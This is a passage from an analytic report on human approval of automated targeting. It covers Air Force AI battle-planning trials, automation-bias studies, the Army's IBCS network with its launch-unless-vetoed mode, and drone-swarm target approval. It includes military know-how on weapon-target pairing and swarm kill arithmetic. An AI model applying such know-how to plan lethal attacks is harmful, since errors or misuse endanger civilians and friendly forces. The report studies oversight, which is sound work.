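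The results for DASH 1 come from an Air Force announcement that Breaking Defense reported. For DASH 2, Breaking Defense calculated in *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) that the software was 400 times faster per plan. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the effort, told DefenseScoop that recommendations came 16 times faster. Nobody has publicly reconciled the two figures.

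Major General Robert Claude, who also works on the program, said that not all of the faster plans were workable. In one example he gave The War Zone, the software proposed an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud (*Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*). Such a match looks sensible on the screen, and a battle manager has to know both the weapon and the weather to reject it.

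Many participants did not know all the weapons. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems. He valued the tools because they suggested weapons he would not have thought of, though he would be least able to check those suggestions.

Reviewers could not practically check most of the output. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or around 300 per problem. At 8 seconds per solution, one person would need 40 minutes to review one problem's solutions and more than 13 hours to review one tool's full output. A battle manager can realistically look only at the top-ranked solutions, so the software makes most of the selection.

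The software's clearest win came in DASH 3, where the comparison with people was uneven. According to Henley in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official Air Force account, the 97 percent was the result for the best of several tools, while the 48 percent was the result for people in general. Ohlund explained other differences in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organizers gave people unfamiliar problems and deliberately put them under pressure. Both sides received about 20 pages of background, and the company with the best tool had reworked all of it so its software could read it. The organizers also replaced the real weapon data that crews know from their jobs with unclassified approximations, to keep the event open to companies and allies.

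The Air Force scored its own trials. In DASH 2, the 711th Human Performance Wing, part of the Air Force Research Laboratory, collected data on operators' performance and workload. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* reports that the laboratory's software assessed runs as they happened in a July 2026 trial that the laboratory helped lead. The laboratory's researchers are qualified to judge, but outsiders cannot check the scores because the public accounts do not identify who judged individual plans, define "valid" only loosely and do not name the companies.

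The published quality figures cover the software's proposals but not the share of bad proposals that battle managers accepted, which is what the laboratory experiments measured and what matters most for human approval. The organizers could measure this with little extra effort by planting a few unsuitable weapons, or a friendly aircraft marked as hostile, among the 20 problems and counting how many of these errors the battle managers accept.

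Trust rose during DASH 3. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who started out skeptical, told Henley that some of the outputs were "about 80% solutions" and that this increased her trust. She treated them as a starting point, which is sensible when there are minutes to spare, but an operator with 10 seconds can only accept or reject them.

The MASH trial in May 2026 linked tools from different companies. One identified objects, another matched capabilities to them and a third proposed courses of action. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) quotes Ohlund as saying that early trends showed much faster decisions, though analysis was still under way. If each tool is right 90 percent of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right only 73 percent of the time. A battle manager who sees only the final plan may be unable to tell which tool went wrong.

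Organizers of the latest DASH, in July 2026, asked for tools that "automate target action recommendations", according to the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*. They changed the rules of engagement during the runs, which was a useful way to test whether people and software detect that an earlier answer no longer applies. No controlled study from 2025 or 2026 of AI advice to Patriot or Aegis crews seems to be public, so the Air Force trials are the nearest recent evidence.

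### Which remedies researchers have measured

The TADMUS test of eight teams supports showing the operator the evidence. This approach also fits the finding by Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman that errors in information support harm performance less than errors in recommendations. In DASH 2, some tools displayed the reasons for their rankings, and DefenseScoop reports that this gave battle managers more confidence. Confidence is a poor measure of success here, because an explanation can also raise it by making a wrong match more convincing.

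Researchers have also tested displaying the computer's own confidence, with mixed results. *Cooperative Human-Computer Decision Making* (1994) reports that when the computer expressed high confidence, people were more likely to accept a wrong decision and looked at less information. In McGuirl and Sarter's *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (2006), 30 pilots in a simulator used an aid for handling ice on the aircraft. Pilots who saw continually updated confidence had fewer stalls than pilots who knew only the aid's overall reliability.

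The results are compatible if people simply act on the stated confidence. Showing the figure then helps if it is lower when the computer is likely to be wrong, and does harm when it is high and the advice is wrong. Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles fitted the descending Tornado well, so a confidence figure based on those criteria might have been high.

*Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) compared two-person crews with people working alone on a simulated flight task. The crews were as likely as the individuals to miss events that the automation failed to report and to follow its wrong instructions. Both crew members had the same aid and instruments, so a second person with separate evidence might still help.

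The same experiment found that training people about automation bias reduced how often they followed wrong instructions, but not how often they missed events that the automation had failed to report.

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, tested a close laboratory equivalent of inserting false tracks into training. They trained 24 people to run a simulated plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who experienced the aid's failures during training later checked its advice more thoroughly than the others. The researchers concluded that such training reduces the risk of misuse but doesn't remove it. No published trial seems to have measured how false tracks in training affect an air defense crew's real performance months later, when the memory of them has faded.

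Inserting false tracks during live operations would keep the memory fresh, but it is more dangerous because a crew might fire at one or dismiss a real missile as a test. The system would have to prevent launches at false tracks and tell crews within seconds that a track had been false.

### What the laboratory leaves out

An experiment can vary one feature at a time, which the combat record never allows, but it cannot reproduce the stakes. Participants lose only points for rejecting correct advice, whereas a Patriot operator who does so could lose the radar and the crew. Fear could make an operator approve too readily or look at the screen more carefully, and experimenters cannot ethically frighten people enough to find out which is more common. The DASH organizers used deadlines to create stress, but deadlines do not reproduce the danger.

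Fatigue can be studied in a laboratory, but most experiments last only a few hours. The Gettysburg's crew had been at sea for months, and its watch changed shifts shortly before the ship fired. Laboratory participants also expect tricks and usually see several wrong recommendations in an afternoon, which probably makes them more alert than a crew that has seen none in a year. Laboratory error rates may therefore understate how often a real crew accepts a bad recommendation.

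Command pressure often has the same effect. In most experiments, participants only have to disagree with a computer. A lieutenant in a Patriot van may also have to disagree with a battalion headquarters that has ordered the shot and may be relying on the same data. An experiment could include a senior officer who passes on the computer's wrong recommendation as an order. That would be closer to the F/A-18 shootdown than any of the studies above, in which participants were free to reject the recommendation.

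## IBCS: recommending shooters across a network

IBCS, the Army's new air defense command network, changes which radars and interceptors can work together but not the equipment itself. As a result, the computer has many more shots to choose from, and many more crews act on the same track. The Army began live firings with the network in 2015 and is now fielding it, but most of the later tests' findings about the operators are classified.

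### One network instead of separate batteries

A traditional Patriot battery's radar serves only that battery's launchers. Portal Obronny, a Polish defense news site, reports that an IBCS crew can assign a threat to any connected launcher, including one in another battery.

IBCS makes it possible to use launchers that would otherwise have no radar data on the threat. The interceptors' speed and range are unchanged. In a development test in November 2022, with no Patriot radar on the network, a Patriot interceptor hit a target resembling a cruise missile.

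Hardware kits connect the existing radars and launchers to an Engagement Operations Center, either directly or through radio relays. The network sends the most important data first when it is congested, according to a report in the trade publication Army Technology on a demonstration by the manufacturer, Northrop Grumman. If an enemy destroys a radar, launcher or command post, other parts of the network can take over its work as far as their equipment allows.

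Before any threat appears, a program called the Integrated Defense Designer suggests where to place equipment for the best coverage. Its suggestions may influence which launchers are within reach when an operator later reviews a shot.

### How several radars produce one track

Fusion combines the measurements of several radars into one track. A radar usually measures distance better than direction. In a hypothetical example, a radar has a distance error of 20 meters and a direction error of 0.1 degrees. For an object 60 kilometers away, the direction error is about 105 meters sideways. A second radar that sees the object at a right angle to the first can correct this, because it measures distance along the line where the first radar is least accurate. Together they can place the object to within roughly 20 meters along both lines of sight.

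Before combining two measurements, the computer has to determine whether they come from the same object. If one radar was set up with its heading off by half a degree, it can place the object more than 500 meters from where the other radar does. The software may then show two aircraft where there is one.

A looser matching rule would remove the duplicate but could merge two real objects. Merging them is dangerous when a friendly fighter is chasing a cruise missile, because the fighter may get the missile's hostile label or the missile may get the fighter's friendly one.

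### One cruise missile, from detection to approval

Suppose two Patriot batteries defend an air base, with their radars facing north and east. A cruise missile approaches from the south at 250 meters a second. Without the network, neither battery would see it. A Sentinel, the Army's smaller air surveillance radar, stands south of the base and detects the missile 40 kilometers out. A relay passes the data to the Engagement Operations Center.

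Army Technology reports that a center has a crew of eight to ten people. Public accounts do not name their positions, but the Army's field manual separates identification from fire control, and the crew may divide the work the same way. The crew's shared display is called the Common Warfighter Machine Interface.

A soldier responsible for identification checks the new track. The track has sent no friendly reply and is outside the routes for returning aircraft, so the soldier labels it hostile. The software compares the launchers that could reach it. The base has PAC-3 interceptors, which are also its main defense against ballistic missiles. A launcher ten kilometers to the south belongs to the Indirect Fire Protection Capability (IFPC), a newer Army system that fires Sidewinders, short-range missiles originally made for fighter aircraft. The software recommends a Sidewinder because it can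 shoot down the target and saves a PAC-3.

With invented speeds for the interceptors, the engagement could run as follows:

| Time after detection | Event | Missile's distance from the base |
|---|---|---|
| 10 s | The software recommends the Sidewinder | 37.5 km |
| 50 s | The operator approves and it launches | 27.5 km |
| 73 s | The Sidewinder reaches the missile | 21.7 km |
| 78 s | The crew sees whether it hit | 20.4 km |
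| 120 s | Last useful launch of a PAC-3 | 10 km |

If the Sidewinder misses, the crew still has about 42 seconds to approve a second shot. The network gives people more time to review the shot in this case because the radar with the best view no longer has to work only with the launchers beside it.

The operator who presses "engage" may not be the person who decides whether to fire. If the battalion holds engagement authority, the crew must first ask the battalion's officers, who look at the same track on the same type of screen. The Sidewinder launcher may also belong to another unit. Its own crew could see whether soldiers are reloading it or a friendly helicopter is landing nearby, but the approving operator would have to rely on the network for that information.

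### "Unless you deny it"

In February 2025, a Northrop Grumman spokesperson at the IDEX arms fair in Abu Dhabi said the company can also put IBCS "in almost a semi autonomous mode", according to Army Technology. In this mode, the spokesperson said, the system recommends shots and "is going to launch on its own, unless you deny it", with the operator "on top of the loop".

This is a veto. In the setting that the spokesperson described, the system can fire on a track that no one has selected, so by the Pentagon's definitions the weapon is operator-supervised autonomous, not semi-autonomous. The company's label, "almost semi-autonomous", is misleading because a buyer could reasonably expect the system to wait for approval.

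The statement is evidence that the setting exists, but weak evidence about how the American army uses it, because it came from a salesperson demonstrating the system to possible customers and describing what it can do. The article does not cover which threats the setting applies to, who may switch it on or whether it is the default. IBCS replaces the control stations of Patriot, which already had an automatic mode, so it would be surprising if IBCS lacked one.

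The Army's own statements leave the same points open. Williams, the program's technical director, writes that data on an enemy launch flows to weapons for "automated engagement or rapid-human decision", but does not specify when each applies. Army doctrine specifies who may order a shot, which under IBCS is usually a battalion or a smaller unit. A battalion commander could, consistent with that doctrine, either switch on the veto setting against ballistic missiles and have the crew supervise, or require approval for every shot.

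Public documents do not show which approval setting applies when one battery's center assigns a launcher from another battery. Suppose one center requires approval for every shot, while a neighboring center has the veto setting on. If the neighboring center assigns a launcher from the first battery, that launcher might fire without anyone's approval while its own commander believes it is waiting for permission. In the F/A-18 shootdown of 2003, the tactical director seems to have made a similar mistake about the mode of launchers located away from him. A safe rule would apply the stricter setting to a borrowed launcher and show that setting on both centers' screens.

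Williams also writes that the Army has prototyped using IBCS to attack. When a radar detects an enemy missile launch, the system works out where the missile came from and passes the location to long-range weapons. The directive's exemption for defensive systems would not obviously cover an automatic shot like this, because its target is a place on the ground and the people there. A person would usually have more time to review such a shot than an interception, although a mobile launcher may soon drive away.

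### The user tests of 2016 and 2020

In May and November 2015, contractors used the system to destroy missile targets in two developmental flight tests. Soldiers first ran it under more realistic conditions in a "limited user test" from March to May 2016 at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico and Fort Bliss in Texas. The test included three 72-hour periods of continuous operation, two missile flight tests and simulated air battles.

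DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, had warned that the system was too immature, but the Army went ahead. The operators' screens lagged and froze, and the median workstation repair took about 13 minutes. A cruise missile flying at 250 meters a second covers about 195 kilometers in that time.

The system had a 6 percent chance of running for 72 hours without a failure that stopped the mission, against a requirement of 90 percent. If such failures come at a constant average rate, the chance of getting through *t* hours is

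$$P = e^{-t/m}$$

where *m* is the average time between failures. A 6 percent chance over 72 hours implies a failure about every 26 hours. The requirement implies one about every 680 hours, so the system would have had to become about 27 times more reliable.

During most of the continuous operations, workstations showed several false tracks when only one target aircraft was flying, and operators often struggled to pick out the real one. The system worked so poorly across levels of command that soldiers could not coordinate effectively with the officers who had authority to identify tracks and order fire. In a survey, 40 percent of operators complained of poor training on the system.

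An approval rule would have helped little in those conditions. A crew that cannot reach the officer who can authorize a shot must either hold its fire or act on older orders, and a crew with several false tracks on the screen may approve a shot at one of them. The Army postponed the production decision planned for November 2016 until Northrop Grumman had corrected the software.

The Army held a second limited user test in 2020 that included live interceptions. Northrop Grumman received a $1.4 billion production contract in December 2021.

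### A classified evaluation

The main operational test ran from August 2021 to October 2022. It combined simulated battles, long periods of tracking live aircraft, three missile flight tests and an attempt by testers to hack the system. DOT&E's fiscal 2023 report, *Army Integrated Air and Missile Defense (AIAMD)*, calls this test adequate to support an evaluation. The evaluation of the system itself is in a classified report from March 2023.

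The classified report covers whether soldiers got the information they needed to detect, identify and engage threats, and whether the system's design and their training enabled them to operate it. The public version gives no results on either point, but it recommends that the Army correct deficiencies listed in the classified report. DOT&E repeated this recommendation in its annual report for fiscal 2024.

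DOT&E therefore published more about operators in 2016, when the system was failing, than after the test that led to full production. It has not made public how often soldiers rejected a recommended shot, how long they took to decide on each one or which setting they used. It also has not disclosed whether testers sent a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder through the defended area. Some secrecy is justified because an enemy could exploit knowledge of what fools a crew. But without knowing whether testers included such an aircraft, the public cannot tell whether a test judged "adequate" examined the mistake that killed aircrews in 2003.

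A further operational test began in June 2025. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) explains that the Army wanted the test to support a decision on equipping operational Patriot battalions in Europe and the Indo-Pacific. Problems with the simulations meant to supply a realistic attack had delayed the start, and the Army had not fully solved them. DOT&E expected to repeat some of the simulated battles and postponed its judgment of effectiveness until at least early 2026. DOT&E's report on this test will also be classified.

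The 2025 account no longer includes the recommendation to correct the earlier deficiencies and does not explain why. The Army may have fixed them, or DOT&E may be waiting for the new test, which was meant to check the corrections.

### Flight tests, and the equipment around the network

The Army and the company reported that the 2025 flight tests succeeded. In August, IBCS used data from a new radar, the Lower Tier Air and Missile Defense Sensor (LTAMDS), to guide a PAC-3 interceptor to a simulated aircraft or cruise missile. Taylor (2025) reports in *Integrated Battle Command System tested by U.S. Army* that this was the first live firing with production hardware.

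On October 2, soldiers of the 3rd Battalion, 43rd Air Defense Artillery Regiment, tracked, identified and destroyed two maneuvering cruise missile targets, each with the first interceptor fired at it. DVIDS's *U.S. Army Conducts Missile Flight Test with Integrated Battle Command System* (2025), an Army release, mentions a "contested environment" but does not describe the interference.

These firings are good evidence that the network can pass accurate data from one unit's radar to another unit's interceptor. It is hard to judge human review from them, because the public accounts mention only targets that the crew was supposed to shoot down, and a crew that approved every recommendation without looking would have had the same perfect score.

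The IFPC launcher and the IBCS operations center had frequent communications faults during simulated missions in tests from July to November 2024, according to DOT&E's *Indirect Fire Protection Capability Increment 2 (IFPC Inc 2)*. The simulation also failed to model the interceptor's flight in most of the engagements that soldiers ordered, so the assessment rests on two live firings. The Army canceled the only flight test with several targets.

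DOT&E's *Lower Tier Air and Missile Defense Sensor (LTAMDS)* rates the new radar "not currently suitable" because its reliability is low and crews need a long time to set it up and take it down. There is not yet enough data to judge how well it performs against tactical ballistic missiles. If a launcher drops off the network, a recommendation can go out of date before the operator approves it, and the operator then has to start again with less time.

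### Poland and Korea

Poland put IBCS into service before any American battery outside the test units. Its first Patriot unit on IBCS, which has two batteries, reached initial capability in December 2024. The Polish government declared the unit fully operational on December 18, 2025, according to Portal Obronny. The U.S. Army announced this four days later in *Republic of Poland declares Full Operational Capability of IBCS-enabled PATRIOT AMD system* (2025).

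The U.S. battalion that fired in the October 2025 test received IBCS at Fort Bliss in December 2024. The first American Patriot battery certified on the system was Delta Battery of the 6th Battalion, 52nd Air Defense Artillery Regiment, in South Korea. Portal Obronny reports that the battery was certified on November 18, 2026, and that the battalion's other batteries were to follow within weeks.

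During the certification, the crew operated radars and launchers at a distance from the control station. This spacing makes the unit harder to destroy with one strike. Certification normally shows that a crew can meet a set standard. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had also completed its required training, so it matters whether the new standard covers false tracks and misidentified aircraft. Neither appears in the public account of the certification.

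The choice between approval and veto will be difficult in Korea. The main threat there is North Korean tactical ballistic missiles, for which crews have the strongest reason to allow automatic fire. But many American and South Korean aircraft would be flying in the same airspace during a war, so mistaking an aircraft for a missile could be as dangerous as it was in Iraq.

### One wrong track on every screen

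A shared picture might have prevented some earlier mistakes. British investigators thought it would have helped the isolated crew that shot down the Tornado. False tracks caused by interference at one radar might also have stood out if a second radar had been scanning the same empty sky.

The same connections spread errors, since a wrong hostile label reaches every screen and makes any launcher in range a possible shooter. In an invented example, a friendly jet flies past four batteries. Each battery working alone has a 1 percent chance of mislabeling it, and each crew stops half of the mistaken shots. The chance that the jet draws fire depends on how the batteries are connected:

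| Arrangement | Chance of a wrong label | Crews that may fire on it | Chance that the jet draws fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four separate batteries | 1% at each | One at each | 2.0% |
| Network that resolves conflicting labels well | 1% overall | One | 0.5% |
| The same network | 1% overall | Four | 0.9% |
| Network in which any wrong label spreads | 3.9% overall | One | 2.0% |
| The same network | 3.9% overall | Four | 3.7% |

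The network can cut the risk to the jet to a quarter or nearly double it, depending on how the software settles disagreements between sources and how many crews may act on the result. Public accounts of IBCS describe neither design choice in detail. The table also assumes that the four crews notice mistakes independently, which is optimistic when they look at the same picture.

The software could require two radars to confirm a track before recommending a shot. This would remove many false tracks, but it conflicts with the main purpose of the network. In the earlier example, only the Sentinel could see the cruise missile, so this rule would have let it through. As a compromise, the software could recommend shots based on one radar's data but mark them clearly, so the operator knows which tracks need a closer look.

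Friendly replies should be treated in the opposite way from hostile labels. If any one radar site receives a valid encrypted reply, the network could show the aircraft as friendly everywhere, even when other receivers are broken. That would be an improvement over a single battery with faulty equipment, but only if the software attaches the reply to the right track. This step can fail, and in the Gettysburg shootdown the ship's fault lay partly in matching such replies to tracks on the Navy's shared network.

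A neighboring unit may be looking at the same fused track, so an operator who doubts the track may not get an independent check by asking that unit. The operator needs to know which radars contributed to the track and whether any of them disagreed, and can find out within seconds only if the display still shows each radar's contribution after the software has combined them.

### Plans for more AI

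Shephard's *Northrop Grumman pushing ahead with smaller Integrated Battle Command System* (September 2026) reports that Northrop Grumman wants to improve the AI in IBCS and that 20 countries have shown interest in the system. The company has worked on a smaller version called the IBCS Adaptive Framework.

In an October 2026 release, reprinted by Eurasia Review as *Northrop Grumman Selected To Build New Variant*, the company also announced a $21 million Army contract for two prototypes of a new mobile workspace, due by June 2027. The workspace is an expandable van with six stations for operators and four for staff. The company lists "automation to advance decision-making" among the technologies crucial to the Army's plans. It has talked of giving soldiers in the field access through a mobile app by about 2030.

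None of these announcements specifies which step the AI would perform, and the risk depends heavily on that. Software that suggests better places for launchers runs long before an attack, when officers have time to check its suggestions. Software that improves the pairing could waste interceptors if it errs, but it would not by itself make a friendly aircraft a target. AI that classifies or identifies tracks could do so, and its mistakes would reach every crew on the network. If it learned from recorded data instead of following written rules, instructors might also find it harder to teach soldiers which flight patterns confuse it.

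The company promotes the system's modular software because it is quick to change and extend. Fast updates are valuable when an enemy introduces a new missile, and after a mistaken shootdown they could correct a bad rule within days. But they also make it harder for crews to know the system's current weaknesses, and not knowing them was one of the main problems in 2003. Testing takes longer than updating. The operational test that began in June 2025 was not due to finish until early 2026. A unit could receive new identification software after its soldiers' last full test, and what they had learned about when to doubt the old version might mislead them about the new one.

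## What air defense shows about approving targets for drone swarms

A drone swarm is a group of drones that divide up their work through software, so one person can direct many at once. When the drones carry explosives, the software does much the same job as IBCS. It matches weapons to targets and may ask a person to approve the result. The American military has run air defense this way for about 40 years, and people on both sides of the debate about swarms cite that experience, though it is a good guide only where swarms and air defense are alike.

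### The same calculation with the roles reversed

Most parts of an air defense engagement have a counterpart in a swarm attack:

| Air defense | Attacking swarm |
|---|---|
| Interceptors on launchers | Drones in the air |
| Incoming tracks from radar | Targets that the drones' cameras find or planners supply |
| Weapon-target pairing | Task allocation, the choice of which drone attacks which target |
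| Approval before firing | The drone waits until a person approves its target |
| Veto | The drone attacks unless a person stops it |
| Standing approval, such as an Auto-Special rule | Limits on target type, area and time that a commander sets before launch |

The assignment formula hardly changes. The value *V_j* is now what the attacker gains by destroying target *j*, and the computer minimizes the total value that survives. The kill probability has to include the chance that the drone reaches the target. If a drone reaches its target 70 percent of the time and destroys it in 80 percent of those cases, the kill probability is 56 percent. Two such drones destroy the target about 81 percent of the time.

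As with the friendly jet, if the software wrongly lists a bus as a military truck, it treats the bus like any other target, so a better allocation makes the attack on the bus more effective.

The comparison with air defense fails in one respect, because drones can take off before anyone has chosen a target, while an interceptor stays on its launcher until a person or a rule fires it at a particular track. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, distinguishes semi-autonomous from autonomous weapons in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) by whether a person chooses the target before activating the weapon. By that definition, the same drones can operate as either type, depending on when a person chooses their targets.

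### Where the two jobs differ

Hawley argues that the Army made a mistake when it adopted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard without considering how different the setting was. Applying air defense's approval rules to drone swarms could repeat that mistake.

An attacker usually has more time than a defender, which makes approval easier. A ship's crew has to respond before an incoming missile hits, whereas a drone circling a parked vehicle can often wait a few minutes for an answer. The advantage shrinks if the target may drive away or if there are very many targets. Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff expect thousands of targets a day in a large war (*Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, U.S. Army War College). Critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 warned that AI targeting may outpace the people who have to authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI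 military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). An attacking commander can relieve some of this pressure by slowing down, which a ship under fire cannot do.

Waiting for approval is also less dangerous for an attacker than for a defender, because a late answer usually just lets the target survive, rather than letting a missile hit the defender's ship. Holding fire until someone answers is therefore an acceptable default for a swarm, though less so when the target is shooting at friendly troops. A one-way drone with a fading battery also gives its operator a reason to approve some target before the drone is lost.

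Approving targets is harder for a swarm that searches an area than for an air defense crew protecting a known place, because the swarm encounters everything in the area rather than only the objects that come toward it. Work describes two American weapons that illustrate the effect of searching a larger area. The CBU-105, which the military used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, releases 40 small weapons over a group of vehicles that a person has already selected, typically within an area of 1,500 by 500 feet. LOCAAS, a small flying weapon developed after the 1991 Gulf War, could hunt for missile launchers across 62 square miles, about 2,300 times as much ground. Tests succeeded, but Pentagon leaders never fielded it because they worried about unintended attacks, especially over larger areas and longer flights.

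The arithmetic supports their worry. In an invented example, an area has 20 civilian vehicles per square mile, and the software mistakes one in 1,000 of them for a launcher. Over 62 square miles, it mislabels 1.24 vehicles on average. If the area also contains five real launchers, about a fifth of the targets on the operator's list are civilian. If the search covers only one square mile around the same five launchers, about one target in 250 is civilian.

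Approval is harder still when people are present. Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, notes in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that militaries have so far used automated weapons mainly against missiles and military aircraft, where civilians are mostly absent. On the ground, a civilian car has no transponder to query, and a soldier may be wounded or surrendering. Attackers also need to be more certain when a mistake would be worse. If striking a civilian bus counts as 50 times worse than letting a military truck go, the target has to be more than 98 percent likely to be a truck. The same calculation gave 91 percent for the friendly jet.

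A camera gives the approver one advantage over a radar operator. A radar track is only a symbol with a few numbers, but an approver looking at a camera picture can recognize a red cross or a child's bicycle without help from the software. This works only if the picture is sharp and the approver has time to study it.

Weaker communications make approval harder. A Patriot operator sits in a cabin connected to the launchers, but a drone swarm may be many kilometers from its operator and under jamming. General Caine said that American forces must expect to be "jammed across the spectrum" (Harper, *Joint Chiefs chairman says U.S. forces must prepare to be ‘hunted’*, 2026). DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, wants teams of robots that divide tasks among themselves and replan when one is lost, without constant direction from a command center (Spider's Web, *Rój dronów ma myśleć. Nie trzeba będzie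 sterować każdym dronem z osobna*, 2026). Such a team could finish its mission under jamming, but its operator might not know that it had changed the plan.

### Has air defense lowered the standard?

Bode and Watts argue that air defense has already shaped what governments regard as acceptable human control. In their account, militaries automated a few tasks at a time, until operators who had once controlled the weapon only supervised it. In some decisions, including the one to fire at the Tornado in 2003, the operators could not realistically judge the target for themselves. Militaries responded to such failures by changing how crews worked, but did not reconsider whether more automation was a good idea. Many countries now operate air defenses this way, so a small human role has come to look "appropriate" even though no government proposed it as a standard.

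They reject that standard and set three conditions for an operator's control to be meaningful. The operator must understand how the system chooses targets and where it is weak, know enough about the situation, and be able to scrutinize the machine's choice instead of over-trusting it. The operator must also be able to stop the attack. They want these conditions written into international law.

Bode and Watts's evidence is a catalog of 28 air defense systems, which at least 60 states have operated, and a close study of four systems involved in shootdowns. The catalog is good evidence that automation has spread, but weaker evidence about what crews do, because it relies on public sources such as manufacturers' marketing and because rules of engagement are mostly secret. Bode and Watts acknowledge that a military may have an automatic mode and not use it. Their conclusion that common practice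 has become an accepted norm is an interpretation.

Official language gives that interpretation some support. In 2014 the British defense minister Lord Astor told Parliament that a human authorizes every release of weapons, even with defensive systems such as Phalanx, the automated ship's gun. His statement is true only if crews avoid the gun's automatic mode or if switching that mode on counts as authorization. Work also bases a recommendation on the past, writing that eight decades of experience show autonomous functions can keep making force more discriminate.

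The record also includes restraint, such as the decision not to field LOCAAS. In *Controlling armed robots*, a 2011 letter in Armed Forces Journal, Hawley wrote that the Army was slowly backing away from using Patriot in fully automatic mode, and that users of other armed robots should take notice. He predicted that such weapons would cause accidents, and that shocked leaders would then impose rules so strict that they took the weapons out of the fight, as happened to Patriot in 2003.

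The case for automatic defense is strongest when many missiles arrive at once. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *47 Seconds From Hell* argues that no person can find the best match between many weapons and a salvo that is a minute from impact. This supports letting the computer do the pairing, but a person could still approve its plan. The argument for dropping approval is that the fastest missiles leave no time for even one human decision. Although Hawley is critical of Patriot, he accepts near-autonomous operation in a large ballistic missile attack.

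The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wants a treaty against autonomous weapons, but in 2020 it wrote that Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome seem to remain under meaningful human control because they work within tight limits, shoot at munitions rather than people, and let a person override them. Bode and Watts support the campaign's call for a treaty but think this view overlooks how little a crew can do in practice.

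Work adds that people also make mistakes. He cites an analysis that found misidentified targets accounted for about half of the civilian casualties American forces caused in the war in Afghanistan, and that people made most of those misidentifications. A fair test of a swarm would compare it with human crews in the same conditions and count the crews' errors too.

The arguments conflict less if one separates defending against missiles from searching for targets on the ground. Automatic defense is justified because there is no time, waiting can be fatal, and the targets are almost always machines. Usually none of these reasons applies to a swarm hunting for vehicles near a town, and the Pentagon's exemption for defensive weapons, which is limited by target and place, would not cover it. The human weaknesses in the air defense record apply more readily to swarms. An operator who sees a finished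 recommendation from a usually reliable machine has the same reasons to accept it whether the weapon is an interceptor or a drone.

International talks have not settled the question. On September 5, 2026, the 128 parties to the United Nations convention that covers such weapons agreed on a nonbinding text, according to TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*. The United States and Russia had pushed for late changes, including to the section on human judgment and control. This fits Bode and Watts's fear that existing practice would undercut the talks, but both countries could have had other reasons to resist limits.

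### What current programs say about approval

A person can approve each target, a group of targets or a whole mission. Public descriptions of swarm programs often leave out which of these is planned.

The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, opened a $100 million prize challenge in January 2026 for an "Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator", software that turns a commander's spoken, typed or touch instructions into tasks for a fleet (DIU, 2026). Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directs the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, wants people to state "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities" in plain language. He calls the human "the ethical decision maker", who must always understand what the system is doing and why.

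DIU's announcement does not specify whether this person approves targets one by one. NextGen Defense reports that the swarms must operate within constraints the operator sets, which sounds closest to standing approval. ExecutiveGov says the software preserves "human oversight", which could mean any of the three arrangements.

A standing approval written in ordinary language could be harder to check than an Aegis rule. An Aegis captain sets numbers for speed, height and distance, and can compare them with recorded traffic. An officer who tells a swarm to "stop military vehicles from crossing the bridge before noon" leaves the software to decide what counts as a military vehicle and whether to attack one that has already turned back. Before launch, the officer would need to see and approve the software's interpretation of the order as well as the order itself.

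The program's pace could help or hurt. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that companies had to be ready to test within ten days of selection, with harder stages over the following six months. Hawley criticizes military programs that leave serious evaluation until the design is almost fixed, and early trials with operators avoid that problem. But he also thinks crews need long experience with difficult cases before they know when to trust a system, and six months of software trials can't provide it. The program was still running in November 2026. *Pentagon Announces Development of Software to Control Drone Swarms* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes a Pentagon statement that the software will let one operator command a mixed fleet.

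Live tests have gone further than the official descriptions. The Pentagon released a video from an effort called Swarm Forge in which one soldier supervised three armed drones as they struck three separate targets. According to Chip.pl's *Trzy cele zwalczone jednocześnie po raz pierwszy w historii* (2026), the soldier gave general orders, and the software organized the attack by set priorities. Each drone was built to continue its assigned task if it lost contact. That is a reasonable default if the soldier has approved the drone's particular target, but if the soldier has approved only the mission, losing the link removes the last chance to reject a wrong target.

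In Sweden, a drone carried out a whole attack under mission approval in January 2026. TechRadar reports that people set the limits and pressed a button to start. The drone then found several objects on a snowy test range, ranked an armored engineering vehicle as the most valuable and bombed it. A pilot stood by with a working link but did not intervene. There were no civilians on the range, so the test could not show whether the drone would have left a civilian truck alone. Defense Daily's *Shield AI’s AI Pilot Software Selected To Provide Collaborative Autonomy* describes another American demonstration, planned for the fall of 2026, in which one operator was to control a swarm of one-way attack drones called LUCAS.

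Several years earlier, four allied nations tested a more specific safeguard in a large exercise. One operator controlled unmanned vehicles in the air, on the ground, at sea and under water. A decision aid took the operator through the steps of an engagement and checked each possible strike against the laws of war, the rules of engagement and standard procedures. The operator could not release the weapon until every step was complete.

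This improves on the Patriot arrangement of 2003, in which readying a launcher was enough to make it fire. Participants in the exercise ranked the aid among the three main strengths of the whole command system and said that it reduced stress, but their opinions do not show how many wrong targets it stopped. A lock of this kind prevents operators from skipping a step but cannot correct a wrong answer, so if the operator or the software has identified a bus as a troop carrier, the later checks may all pass.

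### Eight drones, five targets and one approver

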